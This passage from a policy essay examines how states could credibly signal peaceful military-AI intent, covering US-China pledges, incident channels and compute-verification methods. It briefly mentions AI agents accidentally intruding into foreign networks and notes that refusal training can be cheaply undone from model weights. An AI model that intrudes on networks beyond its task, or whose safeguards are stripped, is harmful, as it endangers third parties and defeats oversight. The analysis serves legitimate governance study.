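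Mueller also considers preventing such attacks through reassurance and rewards, such as sharing technology. In the formula, these make waiting more attractive by lowering p or L. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, would rather shorten the period of uncertainty. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because states are most likely to miscalculate while nobody knows how close anyone is. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies in effect that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which a government has little reason to offer if it thinks it is about to win.

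### When ambiguity helps

Uncertainty can sometimes make it easier for a state to back down. Reid Pauly makes this argument about nuclear programmes in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2022). A government under pressure to give up a weapons project may fear looking weak or dishonest. If the technology also has civilian uses, the government can stop the work and maintain that it never wanted a bomb, and the country that applied the pressure gets most of what it wanted.

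Taiwan, for example, had a secret nuclear weapons programme but always described its nuclear research as peaceful. When the United States pressed it in the 1970s, it could promise to give up the most sensitive work without admitting that the programme existed. This deniability also helped it resume that work in the 1980s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, the United States made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

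Deniability can also help the victim of an attack. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 2009 and 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Neither country has admitted responsibility, and Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged only limited damage. This left Iran under less pressure to retaliate.

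A government could retreat from a military AI project in much the same way. It could move the engineers to other work and say that the laboratory had always been commercial. This would work only if the rival left the story unchallenged, so the rival would do better to complain in private. Public accusations, such as the one the White House made against Moonshot, make a quiet retreat harder because changing course would then look like an admission of guilt.

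Pauly's argument applies less well to AI in one important respect. American officials could see that Taiwan's reactor had stopped, and they arranged to have its spent fuel removed. An army that says it has deleted a targeting model may still have a copy. Deniability would spare its government embarrassment, but it would give the rival no more reason to believe that the project was over.

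## Signals that could show peaceful intent

A government that has deleted a targeting model, or never built one, cannot prove it by saying so. It needs to take a step burdensome enough to deter a government that is secretly keeping such a model.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

In 1997, James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending something it can't get back, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Calling up troops in a crisis does some of both, because the government has to pay them at once and its leader will look weak if she then backs down.

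Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. That makes four combinations, of which scholars had discussed only two. Quek named the others instalment costs and reducible costs. The examples below come from a 2023 CSET report in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI.

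| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment now** | Sunk costs: building centres to test AI | Reducible costs: investing in models that people can interpret more easily |
| **Payment later** | Instalment costs: accounting for the chips in data centres | Tied hands: a public pledge about military AI |

Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must then pay instalment costs to guard and maintain it, which he estimates at about $260 million a year. A reducible cost is one the sender can partly recover. His example is a state that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight. If war comes, the state recovers part of the cost because the shelters reduce its losses.

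Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

### Could a state with hidden military aims copy them?

A government that breaks a public pledge loses credibility only if others find out. Let m be the military benefit of cheating, F the penalty and q the chance that others find out. The pledge restrains a state with hidden military aims only if

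q × F > m

Suppose a state gains 5 from breaking a pledge and faces a penalty of 20 if it is caught. The penalty deters cheating only if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is only 2, so a dishonest state will make the pledge and break it. For a promise not to fine-tune models on targeting data, the chance of discovery is probably close to zero, and even a very large penalty would make little difference.

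Sunk costs are even easier for a government with military aims to copy. Taxpayers fund a national testing centre, and companies bear much of the cost of a licensing scheme. But an army that plans to use AI in battle also needs to test it, so such a government might build the same kind of centre and get more use out of it.

Chip accounting requires staff time and equipment from data-centre operators year after year. A dishonest state could afford this too, but every new set of records gives outsiders another chance to spot inconsistencies. Quek points out that a sender may stop paying some instalments. This is useful for reassurance because a rival would notice missing records much sooner than a secretly fine-tuned model.

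Developers who invest in interpretable models pay for the research first and recover some of the money when customers trust the product, which makes the investment a reducible cost. But military officers also want to know why a model has recommended a target, so a military buyer would repay the investment just as a hospital would. A reducible cost can show peaceful intent only if the state must behave peacefully to recover it.

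CSET had wider aims than identifying peaceful states. Its examples are better evidence that a government or company is careful with AI than that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state may also be careful.

### How the United States could demonstrate restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of signal to an extreme case in which the United States is about to obtain AI powerful enough to let it get its way against any other country indefinitely. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals might attack first if they feared that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince them that it would hold back.

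They see two obstacles to showing peaceful intent. The first is the power shift, which makes good behaviour today weak evidence of what a country would do once nobody could punish it. The second is that a country's aims may change, because new leaders take over or the old ones find power tempting. Jervis similarly argued that leaders can't bind their successors.

Because of the power shift, sunk costs cannot signal peaceful intent. An aggressive United States would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, because it would go on to dominate its rivals, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Tied hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the commitment would have to exceed the gains from domination, and the countries meant to impose it might no longer be able to.

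Patell and Guest therefore propose using several weaker measures together. American diplomats could regularly explain their country's aims, which would also help show that those aims had not changed. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave.

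Other proposals would give Congress more control. The defence secretary can currently limit what most members learn about some of the most secret weapons programmes, and Patell and Guest suggest removing that power for weapons developed with AI. They would also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation. This requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and last only a few hours, so a similar definition could exclude it.

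Three further ideas are much more speculative:

- The United States could place something valuable in escrow, meaning that a third party would hold it and could keep or destroy it if Washington broke its promise.
- Engineers could design weapons that are able to fire only in response to aggression.
- An American first strike could automatically destroy or lock important American assets.

Escrow is the right kind of reducible cost because the state recovers its property by behaving well. But if Washington got everything back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. However, losing chips that seem hugely valuable today might matter little to a country that powerful AI had made far richer,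 and its army might take them back. Congress would also be unlikely to welcome the plan, because current American policy is to keep closer control of advanced chips abroad.

Patell and Guest don't claim that any single measure would be enough. They think a credible promise would be difficult if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and might need technical breakthroughs as well as political effort. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would abuse it.

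The effect of these doubts can be large. Suppose a rival would attack if it put the danger above 5 per cent, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage. If it is certain that the advantage is coming, American reassurance has to bring that 40 per cent down to 5. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so. The danger is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, and reassurance only has to bring the estimate of abuse down to 25 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

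Patell and Guest argue that the United States has reason to reassure its rivals even though companies, not the government, are building powerful AI. They say the government already buys from these companies and may draw closer to them, and that rivals may assume a close link even where there is none. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. Patell and Guest also argue that the United States would offer reassurance for its own benefit, to avoid a terrible war, in answer to the objection that reassurance is a concession to an adversary. They add that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

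Both replies are sound, but some of the measures could backfire. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules about AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready. Outsiders could also check some measures more easily than others. Foreign governments can read an American law or an official's record, but anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The proposals about Congress therefore look stronger as signals than those about the models.

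For everyday military uses, such as planning fuel deliveries, the gain from cheating is modest, so an ordinary penalty might be enough to deter it. But outsiders have very little chance of discovering a breach.

### Brundage's case for research

Former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage thinks engineers and diplomats can improve the chance of credibly signaling peaceful intent if they work on it in advance. His essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, calls this an urgent priority.

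He uses "benign" to mean that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, poses no significant danger to outsiders. Others should have good reason to believe that the organisation won't cause a catastrophe by accident and that it describes its risks and uses truthfully. They should also be confident that it isn't planning deliberate harm, and that they would see signs early enough to react if its plans changed. This last condition is hard to meet when the owner can put the technology to a new use in days.

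Brundage's main argument is that a company or army that suspects its competitors of skipping safety precautions will be tempted to skip them too. If each could see that the others were being careful, all of them could slow down without falling behind. He wants researchers to work out what information would provide this assurance without giving away too many secrets. He also wants governments to track large stocks of computing power so that nobody can run a big project unnoticed.

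He also proposes an international system of rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on American rewards for reporting financial fraud. Rewards would raise q in the formula. If 20 people work on a secret military model and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 33 per cent, above the 25 per cent needed in the earlier example. Brundage warns that the system must neither encourage people to invent violations nor expose them to great danger. The danger would be severe in a country that imprisons or executes people for revealing military secrets.

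His model for testing such ideas is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. He suggests beginning with civilian companies and thinks that armies may eventually test one another's AI. He accepts that some governments may want their AI to look threatening, and that others may refuse to give up their freedom of action. Better methods would help only a peaceful government that already wanted to reassure its rivals.

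### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it undertake, among other things, to review whether new systems are lawful, test them properly and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

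The declaration is not legally binding, so a government that broke it would risk only embarrassment, mostly in front of its allies. Outsiders would seldom learn that an army had skipped a test unless an accident followed. More importantly, a government could comply fully while planning a war of conquest, since its commanders would also want reliable weapons. Endorsing the declaration therefore signals care but gives almost no evidence of peaceful intent.

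In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect a breach, because it would consist of software inside a secret command system. But neither leader had much to gain from a breach, since it would mean letting a machine make a decision as important as starting a nuclear war.

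In the formula, m is close to zero or even negative, so both governments would probably keep the promise without any penalty. For the same reason, the promise could not distinguish a peaceful government from a hostile one. It may still have reassured each side that the other saw the same danger. It did not specify how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that a leader would have when deciding.

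### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China began regular talks on AI in September 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round was part of trade negotiations in the United States. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. At the end of Xi's state visit that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from each side, except that Washington called the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers.

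An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that makes accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. The best-known example is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such measures don't have to show that a state is peaceful, because a hostile state also wants to avoid a war it did not plan.

A working channel could help with AI agents that break into foreign networks by accident. In the earlier example, an observer who discovered such an intrusion raised her estimate that the other state was hostile from 30 to 63 per cent. Suppose that innocent states report 80 per cent of their agents' accidents before anyone else finds them, while hostile states report 20 per cent of their deliberate break-ins as accidents. If the other state reports the intrusion first, her estimate stays at 30 per cent. If it stays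 silent and she discovers the intrusion herself, her estimate rises to about 87 per cent.

That depends on governments knowing what their companies' agents have done. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require it either. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has much more authority over its companies but divides supervision among several bodies.

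Suppose innocent states can report only 30 per cent of accidents because companies do not disclose the rest. The observer's estimate would then be about 53 per cent after a report and 66 per cent after silence, so she would learn little from the channel. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, an allied government, about the Medicare intrusion. A company might take even longer to tell Washington something that Washington would pass on to Beijing.

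In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of talks.

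Either government could walk out of the dialogue, and everybody would know, but it would face few consequences. China suspended several military dialogues in 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. A government that failed to report an incident would also face few consequences, and the other side would notice only if it discovered the incident itself.

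### Human control of military operations

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This agreement covers far more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. Breaking it could also bring much larger military benefits, for instance if letting machines decide allowed an army to act faster than its enemy.

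But it is unclear what would breach the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Washington had also not explained whether an officer could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Without that explanation, a general could approve a plan once and claim that a human was involved in everything the machines did over the following days.

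Even a precise rule would be hard to check, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval and looks the same from outside either way. An unwritten promise with undefined terms and no way to check it is weak evidence of peaceful intent. It may be most useful as a starting point for negotiating a more exact agreement.

The American and Chinese armed forces have been holding separate talks about more familiar dangers. Officers discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). One advantage of these talks is that each navy can see whether the other's ships keep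 a safe distance.

### Mixed messages

In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI and called Chinese models dangerous. Investors heard that the government would support American companies, voters heard that it would be tough on China, and officials in Beijing heard him promise restraint while declaring rivalry. He may have believed all of it, but a foreign analyst can't tell how much of such an interview is policy and how much is meant to please the other audiences.

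Trump's statements are equally hard to reconcile. After the summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "reasonable" regulation, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, his defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The new command may be consistent with human control, but an official in Beijing would have good reason to treat a budget for autonomous weapons as better evidence of intent than a television interview.

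China also addresses several audiences at once. In November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and continued talks about export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking equipment, so China had a commercial reason to appear responsible whatever its army was doing.

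Companies make signals even harder to interpret. CSET argues that a commitment is more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages, and that companies may weigh the costs of a signal differently than governments do. The messages conflicted in the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A Chinese analyst could see Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons as a sign of American restraint, or see the Pentagon's attempt to punish the company as a sign that the restraint would not last.

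The United States could have used the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic to make a binding commitment. If the Pentagon had accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and published it, Anthropic could have complained in public or gone to court over a breach. The United States could then have faced consequences for breaking its promise even if Beijing had been unable to detect the breach. A law would bind more suppliers, as well as later governments. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed either.

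## Why proving peaceful use exposes secrets

Even if Congress passed Kelly's bills, officials in Beijing could not tell from the text whether the Pentagon was obeying them. They could ask to send inspectors into American command centres, but the Pentagon would refuse even if it were following every rule, because the inspectors would also learn how the United States plans to fight.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a theory on this problem. They point out that arms races, like wars, are puzzling because two rivals could agree on the outcome in advance and save the money. Yet the world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman object that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, so they ask why states refuse.

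### How much inspectors need to see

In their model, one state might arm and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive. They must also not teach the inspecting state so much that it would gain more by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned than by keeping it. If *t* is the least access that deters cheating and *s* is the most that is safe, an agreement is possible only if

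t ≤ s

Suppose cheating is unattractive only if the chance of discovery in a year is above 25 per cent, and each inspection has a 5 per cent chance of finding a breach. Five inspections a year would find a breach about 23 per cent of the time and six about 26 per cent, so the inspecting state needs six. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting state, and that each inspection reveals secrets worth 1 to it in a conflict. Six inspections then yield 6, and it keeps the agreement. If the secrets from each inspection are worth 2 instead, six inspections yield 12, and it does better by breaking the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will allow at most four inspections, which would find a breach about 19 per cent of the time.

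In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let the inspectors see more. This assumes that enough access reveals everything, which is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for AI models, since an officer can carry a copy of one in his pocket.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows how this problem can make an innocent refusal look guilty. After the 1991 Gulf War, the same Iraqi security office was responsible for both hiding banned weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to such sites, and senior American officials took this as a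 sign that it had weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

A rival's refusal to let inspectors into a data centre is therefore only weak evidence of military aims. The rival may be hiding either a weapons project or weaknesses in its network that attackers could exploit.

### Integration

How much an inspector learns by accident depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe combine two dimensions of dual-use technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely a state uses a technology across its armed forces and civilian economy. They judge this by the technology's range of uses and by how cheaply people can adopt it for another use.

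An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns a lot about enrichment but very little about the country's tanks. An inspector at a drone factory may discover a weakness that many of the country's other drones share, or see a new power system that a competitor would like to copy. She can also estimate how many armed drones the factory could make in wartime, which would help an enemy decide whether to bomb it.

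A technology can be highly integrated in the military sector but not in the civilian one, or the reverse. Armies use artillery in most kinds of land warfare, but civilians have little use for it except to set off avalanches. Only a few specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the chemical industry supplies almost every other industry. Combining the two dimensions gives four situations.

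| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Permissive zone: states need little inspection and lose little by it | Detection problem: inspectors need close access but see few unrelated secrets |
| **Many uses** | Disclosure problem: inspection would expose a lot, but spies and satellites can often replace it | Dead zone: inspectors need close access and would see too much |

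Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so the test covered 29 episodes.

| Situation | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | Agreements on both: long-range rockets from 1970 and spacecraft until 1970 |
| Detection problem | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early firearms, hypersonic vehicles or long-range rockets before 1970 |
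| Disclosure problem | 16 | Agreements on all, including aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
| Dead zone | 5 | None on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006 or spacecraft from 1970; one on biological weapons, without any verification |

They count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they graded the technologies themselves and already knew how the negotiations had ended. The dead zone also contains only five episodes. For one of these, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement, and states may never have wanted one. The detailed cases are more convincing because archives show what worried the negotiators.

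### Rockets, reactors and the Space Shuttle

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets were still hard to tell apart, so American negotiators asked to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, when the missiles sat in silos and were easy to recognise, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

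Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they explain this success differently. The earlier one, with Coe, credits better spy satellites, and the later one, with Volpe, credits the changes in the rockets. American satellites had found the main Soviet sites by 1962 without solving the problem, which favours the later explanation. Better cameras presumably still helped to count silos.

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology never became easy to tell apart, so states accepted inspectors. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same could be said of data centres today. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for power stations if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency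 (IAEA) check what they do with it.

West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use these inspections to steal secrets from the West German nuclear industry. In the records Vaynman and Volpe cite, German officials did not mention any danger to the rest of the country's defences. They also saw an advantage, since inspectors would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

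Anti-satellite weapons were a much harder case. The superpowers' 1967 agreement not to station nuclear weapons in orbit included no inspections, because American officials thought they could identify such weapons themselves. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre close to satellites and dock with them. The superpowers tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and twice more in the 1980s, but failed each time.

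Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. Americans considered it a civilian vehicle, but the Soviets feared that it could attack satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Washington promised never to use the Shuttle against satellites but could not find a way to prove that it would keep the promise. American officials had the same worry about Soviet spacecraft. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that what inspectors learned could create "an unacceptable risk" to American military and civilian activities in space.

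Worsening relations between the superpowers, which some historians blame for the failure of the satellite talks, can't be the whole explanation. The same governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979, while those talks were stalling. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had very intrusive inspections, and still could not agree about satellites. Each side may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than it admitted.

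### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect that an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that states would refuse this access because they use similar systems for so many other purposes.

Vaynman and Volpe's data can't test this prediction, because it covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Their appendix lists what they left out, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would have graded all three as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits any of them, so adding them would have made the theory look even better. They thought this would be misleading, since states never had much reason to restrain one another's use of electricity.

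The prediction applies a theory about weapons to AI, which mostly isn't a weapon and has more in common with electricity than with torpedoes. The objection they raise against their own excluded cases also applies here. If the United States and China never limit AI, it may be because both gain too much from it, and the difficulty of inspection may hardly matter.

The appendix also describes an episode that resembles AI more closely than most of the 29. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany, where many of about 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Allied inspectors had orders to distinguish general machinery from machinery intended for war material, but found this difficult because many machines could do either job. The firm Rhein-Metall disguised its artillery production as railway work. Coe and Vaynman write that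 British and French officials nevertheless thought the supervision of Germany had worked. The Allies could insist on it because they had won the war, whereas neither the United States nor China can force the other to open its data centres.

How hard AI is to control also depends on what an agreement tries to limit. Inspectors would have to separate military from civilian work to enforce a ban on *military* AI, but not to enforce a limit on all very large training runs, which would apply equally to a hospital's model and an army's. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea from the period between the world wars. The great powers could have made cheating much easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but they were unwilling to give up civilian ones. A limit on training runs would be less drastic, but peaceful users would still have to give something up so that a rival could check compliance.

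Politics may also create opportunities for arms control that the technology alone would not. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make such agreements possible between enemies.

### Counting computation

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states' ability to reach any agreement on AI may depend on their ability to verify it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce such an agreement. Many of the proposals start with compute because large numbers of chips are hard to hide.

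A verifier first has to know how many chips there are. Inspectors could visit a declared data centre and compare the chips in the racks with sales records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers such visits possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

The operator then has to account for what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a procedure for this called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of each chip's activity, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

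Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, which provide 1.8 million chip-days over 90 days, and the verifier confirms 97 per cent of the register. That leaves 54,000 chip-days unexplained. If a forbidden training run would need 500,000, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out there. But the army in the earlier example needed only 192 chip-days to turn a commercial model into a supply planner, so the unexplained chip-days would be enough for about 280 projects of that size.

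The verifier could compare the register with the electricity supply, using a meter that the operator can't tamper with. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computation when the operator is trying to cheat. This is because the energy needed for each operation depends partly on the precision of the numbers and the voltage of the chip, both of which the operator controls.

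For example, the declared work might legitimately use 80 to 100 units of energy. An operator who did it with 80 could use the other 20 for secret work, and the meter would read 100, which is within the expected range. Kimpson and colleagues found that the verifier could tighten the limit with more access, for instance by repeating the declared work under conditions it could observe. Each such improvement requires the operator to reveal more.

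Repeating the work to check it is difficult because AI chips carry out many low-precision calculations in parallel, and the same task can produce slightly different results each time. An operator who cheats could blame any mismatch on this variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that operators also report the details a verifier needs to reproduce an output exactly, so that the check either passes or fails and cheats can't use this excuse. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem that rivals may not trust any one processor to keep the records. Its method records the data going into and out of a cluster of chips as evidence of what the cluster did. It does not try to find computers that the operator never declared.

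A verifier might also restrict the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as especially promising, because the chips could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

The most ambitious method is cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its own use so that any alteration can be detected. Some designs would add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An operator could then prove that a job stayed below a limit without showing the model or its data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) says that such a check should ideally also be much quicker than repeating the work. It cites theoretical limits on quick checks of certain computations, which apply even when secrecy isn't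 required.

### Knowing how much without knowing what for

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, a rival might still not know what a model was for. Suppose the register records that 64 chips fine-tuned a language model for three days to plan deliveries. The entry would be accurate whether the customer was a haulage company or an army. To find out which, the verifier would have to read the training data. An army's data would include its fuel consumption and which bridges its tanks can cross, and the army could hardly show that to a country it might have to fight.

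A verifier who asks only about quantity can therefore accept a narrow answer that reveals little. But the information that would reveal purpose is among the things an army most needs to hide. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and better meters will not remove it, because the verifier would learn the purpose and the secret from the same file.

Small projects may not appear in the register. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It therefore suggests other sources, such as secure channels for whistleblowers and systematic reading of scientific papers, which the IAEA already does for nuclear research. These could reveal a project's purpose without opening a data centre to inspectors, but only if someone reports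 the work or publishes it.

### Better monitoring and better spying

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that even a narrow check on quantity may reveal more than it seems to. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Neither would have to stop anything, and each would get a warning of what the other is doing.

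The records would still be useful to a spy. They could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even if a site reported each week only whether it had run a job above the limit, a year of reports would show when the company trains its models and how long the training takes. A rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases. It could also store the data until it had a better AI system to analyse it.

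Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying, so the rival asks for more access. Better AI helps the monitor both detect cheating and spy, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit whatever uncertainty remains. Daley's example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963, when instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, and neither came from a scientist. Opponents of a ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. This was physically possible,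 but people disagreed about whether anyone could do it in practice. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful, expecting new tools to make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The INF Treaty is some evidence for this view. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself. The final treaty was much narrower. At a Soviet missile factory, American inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another device used under the treaty. Inspectors measured neutrons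 from missile warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

Fujimoto and Benz stress that experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an agreed standard. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's weights and reach conclusions they would all accept. Attestation could produce an equally narrow answer about quantity, but nobody has found a comparable way to measure purpose.

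Engineers are working on the part of this problem that technology can solve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, describes in the *Summary* of its papers a way to detect training without reading everything on a chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could use and that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. Daley wants designers to aim for filterability, his term for the inspected side's ability to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced disclosure in six limited tasks, but accepts that no one has shown it would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

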